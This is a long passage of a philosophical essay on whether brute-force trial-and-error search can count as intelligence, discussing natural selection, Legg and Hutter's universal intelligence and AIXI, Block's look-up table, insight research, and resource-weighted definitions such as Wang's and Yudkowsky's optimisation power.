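The estimates of bits per generation don't bear on Dennett's claim, because a search that ran a million times faster would comprehend no more. Better evidence for the claim is that although a harmful mutation sometimes spreads by luck, natural selection never favors a worse design because it could lead to a better one later. But anyone who thinks intelligence is just the ability to get results can agree with Dennett and still call evolution intelligent. Dennett also thinks comprehension comes in degrees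 and consists of many smaller competences, so his phrase doesn't mark a sharp line between evolution and minds.

### Producing a mind and being one

Trial and error can produce minds, since it produced ours. Branwen describes evolution as a slow outer process that builds faster learners. Survival gives very little information about any one decision, just as a company can't learn from bankruptcy alone which of its million decisions was the mistake. A brain gets feedback much sooner. A child who burns her hand on a stove learns to avoid it that day, without any change in her genes.

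Worden's limit allows at most about 10 million bits for the design of any animal brain, built up over half a billion years. The rapid growth of the human brain took only about two million years, so Worden thinks that at most a few per cent of its design is new, and that it differs from other primate brains mostly in having more circuits of a similar kind.

A process can build a mind without being one, and the evidence on whether evolution is intelligent is mixed. Its designs are excellent and extremely varied, but it finds them without foresight and cannot transfer a solution from snakes to foxes.

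It is also unclear how easily trial and error could produce minds again. Carl Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) estimates the computing power needed to rerun the evolution of nervous systems, allowing for 10^25 neurons over a billion years. Even with a very simple model that needs 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, finishing the run in one year would take 10^37 operations per second. Today's fastest supercomputers perform around 10^18. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed, for example by selecting directly for intelligence, which natural selection did not do.

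But the estimate assumes that a rerun would succeed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. If evolving intelligence took extraordinary luck, people would still find that it had evolved on their planet, but a second run of the same size would probably fail.

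## Definitions that count only results, and the look-up table objection

Natural selection works without foresight, but this counts against its intelligence only if intelligence depends on how a system works. Under a results-only definition, intelligence depends only on what the system achieves. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most precise definition of this kind. It starts from an informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and derives from it a formula called universal intelligence.

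### The formula

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each right guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. A more capable player would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

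The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

An environment with a 10-bit description therefore has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description a weight of about one in a million. An extra 0.001 of reward in the first adds about as much to the score as going from zero to full reward in the second.

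Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they think intelligence includes preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts (Occam's razor). Someone continuing the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. The unequal weights also mean that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, since it gives all problems equal weight.

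The formula counts expected results, so luck adds very little to a score. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. He hands over each note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no, but he will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player who has noticed that saying yes gets the money says yes and dies, while one not intelligent enough to notice might say no and survive. The first player would still have the higher universal intelligence, because noticing patterns leads to better results in most environments. Likewise, a student who gets one good mark by guessing can't expect to do it again.

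### Why Deep Blue scores below a simple learner

Legg and Hutter use the formula to rank several agents. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, except for agents that try to do badly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low. A very basic learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. It takes the action with the best record 90 per cent of the time and a random action the other 10 per cent.

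To see why Deep Blue scores lower than the simple learner, suppose a description of chess takes 1,000 bits, which is probably too few. Perfect play would then add at most 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, to Deep Blue's score. If the learner earns 0.01 more than Deep Blue in a single 20-bit environment, that adds about 10^−8 to its score, which far outweighs perfect chess. Legg and Hutter think this ranking is right because intelligence includes adapting to new situations. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

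The simple learner works by trial and error. It proposes actions at random, uses the rewards to test them, and uses the table as its memory. Deep Blue also relies heavily on search, so the difference in their scores comes from breadth, not from one searching and the other thinking.

Better learners score higher still. Suppose an agent earns a reward only when it does something different from what it did last time. The simple learner can't discover this, but a version whose table covers the last two turns can. In a playground, climbing a slide earns nothing, but sliding down earns over five times as much as resting for both turns. The simple learner mostly stays at the bottom, while a version that looks two turns ahead does better.

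Legg and Hutter could not say where humans would rank. They suspected that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for processing what human senses detect. The formula therefore ranks systems without showing which scores are far above human level, as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.

### An exhaustive search gets the highest score

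AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit what has happened so far. It considers every possible future in each environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses per turn, looking 20 turns ahead means considering 10^40 futures for each environment, and there are infinitely many environments.

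No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. Even if one could, calculating all the expected rewards would be infeasible. But Legg and Hutter present AIXI as their example of a superintelligent agent, and it is an ideal form of exhaustive search. It considers all the bad actions along with the good ones and is not penalized for doing so.

AIXI's definition specifies only which action it takes, so a machine that found the same actions by some shortcut would get the same score. The highest score therefore requires neither brute force nor anything cleverer, and line 2 of the three-line argument, that trying a great many bad solutions takes no intelligence, makes no difference to the result.

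### The case against counting resources

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence, several of which mention limited time or computing power. They consider such a clause "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are unavoidable, every real system is already subject to them, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. If the limits are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful way to compute, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent.

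Legg and Hutter add that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter think efficiency is important and describe getting the most intelligence from each unit of computing as a key goal of AI, but they consider it separate from how intelligent a system is.

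The rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size, but a weaker one for the claim that resources never matter. Someone could agree about the rat and still have doubts about a machine that needs a trillion trials to do what a child does in ten. A clause about resources also sometimes makes a difference, because two systems under the same physical limits can achieve the same results with very different amounts of computing, and only a definition that mentions resources would distinguish them. The question is whether that difference should count as a difference in intelligence.

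Under a definition that counts only results, a system that succeeded by trying enormous numbers of candidates would be superintelligent if it far surpassed humans in a wide enough range of environments. The code-breaking program is too narrow to qualify. A broader system might still be impossible to build because it would need too many trials.

### Trials in the world still lower the score

Universal intelligence doesn't count computing power, but it still penalises some kinds of trial and error because an agent has to act while it learns. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns, the first has earned about 90 and the explorer only 36, and the explorer doesn't catch up until turn 640.

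Their final formula makes this more severe in some environments. Because the total reward can't exceed 1, the reward available each turn has to shrink over time if the environment keeps giving rewards forever. If it halves every turn, an agent that spends its first ten turns on useless trials misses 99.9 per cent of the total.

Trials that an agent runs internally don't lower its score, because the environment waits for its next action. An agent could simulate a trillion moves before making one, and its score would be the same as if it had chosen that move immediately. The formula is therefore a poor guide to situations where time matters, such as a fire or a timed game. But trial and error affects the score more than it first appears to. If two systems eventually find equally good solutions, the one that makes fewer mistakes in the world scores higher.

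This kind of definition is hard to apply to natural selection, which has no obvious goal or reward. Legg and Hutter remark that if success meant having many offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

### Rankings depend on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language, or more exactly on the theoretical computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They admitted that changing the machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

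Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for every agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. They also proved that an AIXI built for one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible on another.

One of their examples gives 99.9 per cent of the total weight to a single environment in which the first action permanently determines whether the agent earns full reward or none. Trial and error is useless there because no agent gets a second try. Every agent therefore scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever its other abilities. To produce this weighting, an ordinary reference machine only has to be changed so that the programs for all other environments are about ten bits longer and the remaining weight goes to the special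 one.

Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural but know of no successful way to define a natural one. Choosing only machines that can easily imitate some standard machine doesn't help, because someone still has to choose the standard. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The simple learner probably beats Deep Blue on any reference machine that people would choose, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

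Others have criticised different parts of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weights. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a program can only approach the true score in the limit, which makes it difficult to build a practical test. These problems are serious for the formula but less serious for results-only definitions in general, because someone could choose different environments and weights and still ignore how the agent works.

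### The machine that looks up its replies

Leike and Hutter also prove that a look-up table can score almost as high as AIXI. The table lists what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise during the first k turns. Rewards after turn k hardly matter if k is large enough, so how the machine acts after that makes little difference to its score. With ten possible responses per turn, a table for 20 turns would need about 10^20 entries. Nobody knows how to fill it in, since nobody can run AIXI, but a machine that had the table would only need to read from it.

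Many people would hesitate to call such a machine intelligent. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) used a similar machine to argue that no behaviour is enough for intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had mentioned the idea in 1956, but Block was the first to work it out in detail. Block was arguing against the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

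Block starts from the fact that a typist can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They then record the conversations they kept in the machine.

When the judge types a first sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this for an hour. Its replies make sense whatever the judge says, but Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its replies is that of the programmers.

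The table would be enormous. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. He also describes a smaller version that stores only one reply to each remark, so that the number of possibilities grows only when the judge speaks. With 50 remarks by the judge, it would still have to store about 10^750 conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

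Block replies that he only needs the machine to be logically possible, since he is discussing what the word "intelligence" means. To show how performance can mislead, he describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Once people know this, they stop treating his moves as evidence that he is good at chess.

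According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often describe Block's example as a knockdown objection to the test. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. "Superintelligence" is closer to the second sense. One could therefore consistently say that the machine has no thoughts and that it performs far better than any human. Whether to call it a superintelligence would then depend on whether an "intellect", to use Bostrom's word, has to think.

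### Replies to the table

Legg and Hutter accept that an agent that succeeds in a huge range of environments is intelligent, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Their position is consistent, and reasonable for someone who mainly wants to know what a machine can do. But even for that purpose, knowing how the machine works helps. Block's machine cannot reply once its recorded conversations run out, and talking to it during the hour they cover would not reveal this.

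Another reply is that the table can't exist, so anything that passes a long enough test must work in some other way. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts Block's point that passing doesn't logically prove intelligence, but argues that it can prove it statistically. His argument uses interactive proofs, a computer science method in which someone checks a claim by asking unpredictable questions. A machine with limited memory can store replies to only a tiny share of the questions it might get, so it would almost certainly fail if it relied on stored replies alone. Shieber concludes that the remaining chance of error is too small to make any conceivable difference.

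Shieber later calculated how long such a machine could last in a Turing Test. His supplement *Calculating the critical Turing Test length* (2014) shows that the answer depends on the size of the machine's storage and how much information fits into a given space. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he reports that no memorising machine could pass a Turing Test longer than a few seconds. Block's own figures suggest a similar limit. If every particle in the observable universe stored one conversation, the table could cover five remarks by the judge but not six.

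The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a person's brain stays the same size. A physically possible machine must therefore compress, producing its replies from something far smaller than a list of them. For example, a table of all the products of two 20-digit numbers would have 10^40 entries, but a page of instructions for long multiplication is enough to work out any of them.

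These replies work well against the table, but they don't show that whatever replaces it is intelligent. A pocket calculator also compresses the multiplication table, and few people think it understands numbers. Block's more ambitious example is a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body. It would not need more storage for a longer conversation, but Block doubts that it would be thinking. He admits that he has only sketched the case for this. It is also much less obvious than his verdict on the table, because an accurate calculation would include everything that happens in her brain.

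*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) objects to some ways of making the table. The table must be exhaustive and not rely on a vague set of tricks, and it must not come from conscious beings who act out the responses to all possible inputs. The second condition rules out Block's team of programmers imagining Aunt Bertha. If people had worked out every reply, each one would be the product of real thinking done before the conversation. This fits Block's view that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, but it makes the example less disturbing.

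### Does the objection apply to search?

A search differs from Block's machine because nobody gives it the answers. A program can find the right key by testing a billion of them, even though no programmer knew the key beforehand. Block himself says that if people built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own and not its makers', just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to her parents.

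But in a footnote, Block adds that his machine is unintelligent because all it does is look things up, not because it repeats other people's answers. It would be just as stupid if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He says it lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he thinks may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, but he doesn't explain this much further.

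By that standard, the key-testing program is no better than the table, because it replaces intelligence with an enormous number of trials, just as the table replaces it with an enormous memory. So Block's verdict probably applies to pure brute force with a very simple tester.

The verdict applies much less clearly to other searches. A machine could, for example, take part in a conversation by generating sentences at random until one is a sensible reply. On Block's figures, only one grammatical sentence in 10^15 makes sense, and far fewer would answer the judge's question. The proposer is completely blind, but the tester has to recognise a good reply, which requires knowing what the question means, what the speakers have already said and what a person might plausibly believe. A machine with such a tester would already have much of what it needs to hold a conversation.

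The code-breaking program needs nothing like this, because checking a key is easy. Two searches can therefore propose candidates equally blindly, and run the same large number of trials, but differ greatly in how much they understand. They can also differ in understanding because of what their proposers know. Unlike a table of stored answers, a search that has learned which candidates are promising can use that knowledge on a problem nobody has seen before.

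The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to prevent an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step in a problem multiplies the work. Dennett suggested adding this requirement to the behavioural definition, so that a machine would have to give sensible replies without such an explosion. Block answers that anyone who adds it already accepts his main point, that intelligence depends partly on what happens inside the machine.

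Block also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his table might pass. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail, because people may also rely on methods that work only for problems of moderate size. This is a good objection to using the condition as a sharp boundary, but it doesn't rule out treating the condition as a matter of degree, where a system counts as more intelligent the longer it postpones the explosion.

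### Understanding and insight

Block excludes one kind of process without saying what intelligence requires. Other process-based definitions include a requirement, such as understanding. The best-known argument for requiring understanding is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a book of rules to answer written questions in Chinese. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man is only matching shapes. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program.

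Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it affects performance. If it does, a measure that covers all environments already includes its effects. If it doesn't, they are not sure how to define it. Searle would say that this leaves out his question, which is whether anyone in the room knows what the symbols mean.

Whether or not Searle's argument is sound, it applies to every program, including those that find an answer directly rather than by trial and error. Someone who accepts it should deny that any computer understands by running a program, and the three-line argument adds nothing to that conclusion.

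A demand for insight does concern trial and error, and psychologists have argued about it for more than a century. In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), Edward Thorndike described putting hungry cats in boxes they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. The cats scratched and bit at everything until they happened to do the right thing. On later attempts they escaped faster, but the improvement was usually gradual. One cat took 160 seconds the first time and seven seconds on its twenty-fourth attempt, and its times rose and fell many times in between. Thorndike argued that if the cats had understood how the box worked, their times would have dropped suddenly and stayed low.

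Wolfgang Köhler disagreed, at least about apes. In *The Mentality of Apes*, published in German in 1917, he objected that Thorndike's cats could not see how the latches worked, so they could do little but try things at random. Köhler gave chimpanzees problems in which everything they needed was visible. In his most famous example, a chimpanzee called Sultan had two hollow sticks, both too short to reach a banana outside his cage. After more than an hour of failure, Sultan was playing with the sticks when he happened to hold them in a line. He pushed one into the end of the other and immediately used the longer stick to get the banana.

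Köhler considered this insight, because Sultan used the long stick for its purpose as soon as he had made it. But chance and failed attempts had also played a part. In later experiments, such solutions depended heavily on experience. In 1945, Herbert Birch reported that most of the young chimpanzees he tested failed to rake in food with a stick. After three days of playing with sticks, they all succeeded quickly. In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck at a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach, the pigeons pushed the box under it and climbed up, although nobody had taught them to combine the two actions.

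Birch's chimpanzees and Epstein's pigeons used old skills in a new way without first trying every possible combination, so these results don't show that insight is an illusion. But a sudden solution may depend on many earlier trials, so an observer who sees only the last minute can easily overestimate the difference between insight and trial and error.

### Is human creativity trial and error?

In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thinking needs what amounts to a proposer, a consistent tester and a memory. He called the proposed variations "blind" in the same sense as mutations, so some ideas can be more likely to arise than others, but not because they are right.

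Campbell knew that people don't try everything. An experienced plumber with a leaking pipe starts with the repairs most likely to work. He argued that such shortcuts contain knowledge that people, or their ancestors, originally gained by blind variation and selection. He added that the shortcuts themselves involve trials at some level, for example in imagination. If he is right, a definition of intelligence that excludes trial and error would exclude human creative thought.

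The evidence is mixed, partly because most of the supposed trials are hidden. In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe had people repeatedly rate how close they felt to solving a problem. The ratings rose gradually for algebra problems, but for insight problems they stayed low until just before the solution. This shows that people often don't notice themselves getting closer. An unconscious blind search could explain the result, but so could a process that doesn't involve trials.

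Studies of experts are harder to reconcile with blind trials. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud, and found that grandmasters mainly examined better moves than weaker but still strong players did, not many more moves. Campbell could say that the grandmasters' knowledge came from thousands of earlier games, which is surely at least partly true. But the moves they consider when choosing are far from blind guesses. Their earlier games also don't show that they gained all their knowledge by blind trials, since much of it came from books and teachers.

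Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* are a rare record of an artist's attempts. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who has defended a version of Campbell's theory, found that the sketches did not get steadily closer to the finished painting. This is what one would expect if Picasso sometimes followed ideas that led nowhere. Robert Weisberg, a critic of the theory, pointed out that the basic composition was there almost from the beginning and drew on Picasso's earlier work. Both observations can be true, because unsteady progress shows that Picasso could not foresee which ideas would work but does not show that he chose them blindly.

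The evidence supports the claim that creative people try many ideas and reject most of them, but not the stronger claim that the ideas are blind in any sense that would make a mathematician comparable to a program testing keys. Campbell's theory can explain almost any amount of guidance as the result of earlier trials, but that makes it a theory about where knowledge comes from and leaves open how people use it.

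A process-based definition that excluded all trial and error would therefore probably exclude much of the best human thinking. A more plausible version would exclude only searches guided by almost no knowledge of what to try or what makes a solution good. The key-testing program would still not count as intelligent, but a system that had learned to propose good ideas might, even if it had to reject most of its proposals.

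## Definitions that weigh results against resources

The key-testing program may also fail to count as intelligent because it uses so many trials. If so, we can tell brute force from a better search without settling what understanding is. Newell and Simon had this idea when they wrote that the task of intelligence is to keep search from exploding.

In a typical chess position, a player has about 30 legal moves. Looking ten moves ahead, five for each side, means examining about 590 trillion lines of play. Considering only the three most promising moves at each turn reduces that to about 59,000. If both searches lead to the same move, the selective one has examined ten billion times fewer lines. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (and consequences)*, notes that the top chess programs of the time checked every possibility at least four moves deep, while people are selective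 even two moves deep. He adds that the programs still needed substantial chess knowledge to reach grandmaster strength.

Several short definitions of intelligence include a limit on resources. AI researcher Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes a 1976 definition by Newell and Simon, which requires behaviour that serves the system's ends "within some limits of speed and complexity". Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition requires quickly finding a solution in a search space that looks immense to observers beforehand, so intelligence depends partly on the observer. A thief who opens a four-wheel lock in 40 tries seems brilliant to someone who thinks he had to search 10,000 combinations, but less so to someone who knows he can feel each wheel catch.

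Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources. This definition compares a system's performance with the best it could do with those resources. The AI researcher Stuart Russell developed a more precise version called bounded optimality, in which a system behaves as successfully as its information and computing power allow. Brute force can sometimes meet this standard. If a chip is too small to hold anything cleverer than a loop that tries every key, that loop may be the best program it could run. Taken literally, these definitions rate a very limited machine that makes perfect use of its hardware above a person who doesn't make full use of their abilities.

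### Wang's definition

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system has insufficient knowledge if it doesn't know a procedure that solves its problem perfectly, and insufficient resources if it lacks the time or memory to run one. The system also has to work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must also accept tasks its makers did not foresee.

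The key-testing program doesn't qualify because it uses a procedure that always works, and breaking one code doesn't change how it attacks the next. Wang considers a fixed ability like this the opposite of intelligence and calls it "instinct" in animals and "computation" in computers.

Natural selection doesn't meet Wang's definition either, because he requires a single system to adapt during its own lifetime from its own experience, and mutations aren't guided by experience. A system that used its failed attempts to decide what to try next could qualify, however many attempts it made.

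A trial-and-error system could count as intelligent under Wang's definition even if it kept failing. Wang counts the attempt to adapt, not its success, because the future may differ from the past. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reply that success at tasks should matter slightly more, which would better fit how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. This seems right, since few people would call an animal intelligent if it constantly changed its behaviour and never got any food. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* comes closer to their view by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources.

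Wang disagrees with Legg and Hutter, who wanted to leave resources out of the definition of intelligence. He argues that all the intelligence tests he knows have an explicit or implicit time limit, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to go through every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. These are good reasons to think that the ordinary word "intelligence" involves resources, but they don't show that a researcher who wants to measure something else is mistaken. Wang says explicitly that he isn't calling Legg and Hutter's definition wrong.

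### Optimisation power

Wang's definition sets a condition for intelligence but doesn't put a number on it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a measure in bits. It starts with all the possible outcomes, ranked by how much the system prefers them, and counts how many are at least as good as the one the system achieved:

optimisation power = −log2(share of outcomes that are at least as good)

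*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the system scores two bits. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits. Two independent outcomes that unlikely score about 40 bits together, because their probabilities multiply and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition.

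The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. It also doesn't reflect how the system achieved an outcome. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about outcomes that Einstein can't, but he isn't more intelligent than Einstein. The economist Robin Hanson similarly asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals.

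Yudkowsky replied that he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits in any one domain. "Cross-domain" means the system can reach good outcomes in many fields, including unfamiliar ones. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can learn to build both. "Efficient" means the resources used matter, and his first suggestion was to divide optimisation power by them.

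### Bits per test

The hidden string of 100 bits shows what the division does. Only one string in 2^100 is right, so every method that finds it earns 100 bits of optimisation power. The methods differ enormously in how many tests they need:

| Method | Tests | Bits per test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing whole strings | 1.3 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^-29 |
| Flipping random bits | 450 | 0.22 |
| Flipping bits in order | 101 | 0.99 |

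This makes the complaint about brute force precise. Guessing whole strings achieves as much as the other methods, but its efficiency is practically zero. The comparison is fair only if all three methods use the same tester, which counts the correct bits.

However, a high score doesn't show much intelligence. A program that already contains the string needs only one test, so it gets 100 bits per test without searching. Block's conversation machine has the same advantage, because finding a stored reply takes far less work than thinking of one. The machine looks wasteful only if its memory, or the work of filling it, counts as a resource.

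### Trials and the size of the search space

A commenter called Tim objected that optimisation power doesn't account for the number of trials, or for how many of them must run one after another. He listed more common ways to judge a search, such as the time and cost of finding a solution. Dividing optimisation power by the number of trials would meet part of his objection.

The ranking changes if we count only the trials that have to wait for one another, as with the crop that needs a season for each test. Random flips take about 450 rounds, while single flips tested side by side take only two. Whole-string guesses don't depend on one another, so with enough machines they could all run in one round. That would make whole-string guessing, the blindest method, the most efficient of the three.

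Tim also pointed out that search spaces often have no natural limit, and that enlarging one may not make the problem harder. Suppose someone wants the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. They could search programs smaller than one gigabyte or smaller than ten. They would start with the shortest either way, so the work is the same, but the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score. Dividing the score by the resources used doesn't remove the difference, because the resources are the same in both cases.

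Weighting simple programs more heavily would limit this effect, but the scores would then depend on a reference machine, as they do for universal intelligence. A related problem is that scores depend on what we expect to happen by default. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same outcome can be worth very different numbers of bits.

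### A string of zeros and a pleasant song

Another commenter, Toby, compared two tasks. In one, a system has to output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the ten million bits have to form an audio file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits. The difference would be only about 20 bits if a million times as many strings qualified, but Toby's point is that the song should be worth more, because it is obviously much harder.

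Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people immediately think of a short program that solves it. The task really would be harder for a system that tried random strings and learned only whether each was acceptable. He thinks people are impressed by a more complicated quantity, which should be defined in terms of optimisation power.

This defends optimisation power well as a measure of rarity, but less well as a measure of intelligence, because a reply to Yudkowsky notes that a tester that gave partial credit would again make the first task far easier than the song. Dividing by computing power also makes Toby's problem worse. A loop that prints ten million zeros needs only a few operations for each bit, while a program that composes songs probably needs vastly more, so the loop would count as a far more efficient optimiser. Only the "cross-domain" part of Yudkowsky's definition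 prevents the loop from counting as highly intelligent, since all it can do is print zeros.

### Hanson's objection to dividing

Hanson's main objection was that simply dividing by resources makes little sense. In a blind search, for example, picking the best of 1,000 random candidates yields about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per trial, while picking the best of a million yields about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per trial. The same method therefore seems 500 times less intelligent when it runs for a million trials instead of 1,000.

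Yudkowsky compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thinks the second is probably much better designed. This is plausible, because doubling the number of blind trials adds only one bit, not 40.

Hanson proposed using production functions instead. In economics, a production function describes how output depends on all the inputs, such as how a farm's harvest depends on land, labour and fertiliser. For a search, it would show the result at every budget. In the 100-bit problem, if the search has to stop after ten tests and return its best string, guessing whole strings gets about 57.7 bits right on average, while flipping bits in order gets 54.5. After 100 tests, guessing gets about 62.5 and flipping about 99.5. Guessing is better for very small budgets but much worse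 for larger ones, which no single ratio can show.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky answers that Hanson's rates of return are also ratios, of a little extra output to a little extra input. He also doubts that economic methods suit the inputs and outputs of minds. A second copy of a file is worth almost nothing, unlike a second tonne of wheat, which is worth about as much as the first. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand memories, it is unclear how much of a resource she has used. Economists can compare unlike goods by their market prices, but people have to set those prices, and a society of foolish investors will set them badly.

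These difficulties are as serious for Yudkowsky's own measure as they are for production functions. He admits this, calling the division "handwaving" that mainly reminds people to pay attention to resources. He says he may have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. Some pairs of systems would then have no ranking. *A General Theory of Intelligence* similarly proposes that, all else being equal, a system is more intelligent if it adapts faster or uses its resources more efficiently.

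Wang's book then turns these comparisons into a number. A system that is more intelligent than m of n comparable systems has a degree of intelligence of m/n. But this number depends on which systems are compared. A system that beats three out of four has a degree of 0.75, and adding 16 very poor systems to the group would raise its degree to 0.95 without improving the system.

### Which resource should count?

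A partial ordering works well when one system uses less of everything. Often, though, each system saves one resource by spending another. Suppose two systems look for a better tomato and find the same variety. One grows 10,000 plants over five years, breeding from the best each year. The other simulates a billion plants in a computer model and grows only the 100 most promising. With invented but reasonable figures, the comparison might look like this:

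| Resource counted | Field search | Model search | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants grown | 10,000 | 100 | Model search |
| Computing operations | 10^6 | 10^21 | Field search |
| Time for the search | 5 years | 1 year | Model search |
| Money for the search | $50,000 | $2,000 | Model search |
| Design work beforehand | 1 week | 3 years | Field search |
| Money, including design | $53,000 | $452,000 | Field search |

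The two systems get identical results, so a definition based only on results would not distinguish them. Under a definition that also weighs resources, either can be the more intelligent one, depending on the resource. Which resource to count depends on the purpose. A farmer with only one growing season left should prefer the model, if it already exists, while someone without a large computer can't use it.

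Design work is especially hard to assign to particular results. If the model search can find ten different varieties without further design, it uses fewer resources overall, design included, than ten field searches. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, which has to find good moves in every game although its programmers had to design it only once. Whether the design counts also affects how intelligent people seem. The human brain is the product of billions of years of natural selection, so humans are extremely inefficient if those trials count, but if they don't, it seems unfair to count all the trials that went into making a machine.

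Even computing is hard to measure in a brain. Smith estimated an upper limit for the brain's raw processing power of between 4 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^17 bit operations per second, compared with about 5 × 10^17 for a computer processor from 2005. Because the brain estimate alone spans a factor of a thousand, any ratio of human intelligence to computing is very rough. The brain's advantage is clearer when measured by energy, since Smith estimates that the brain uses 13 to 15 watts and the processor about 100.

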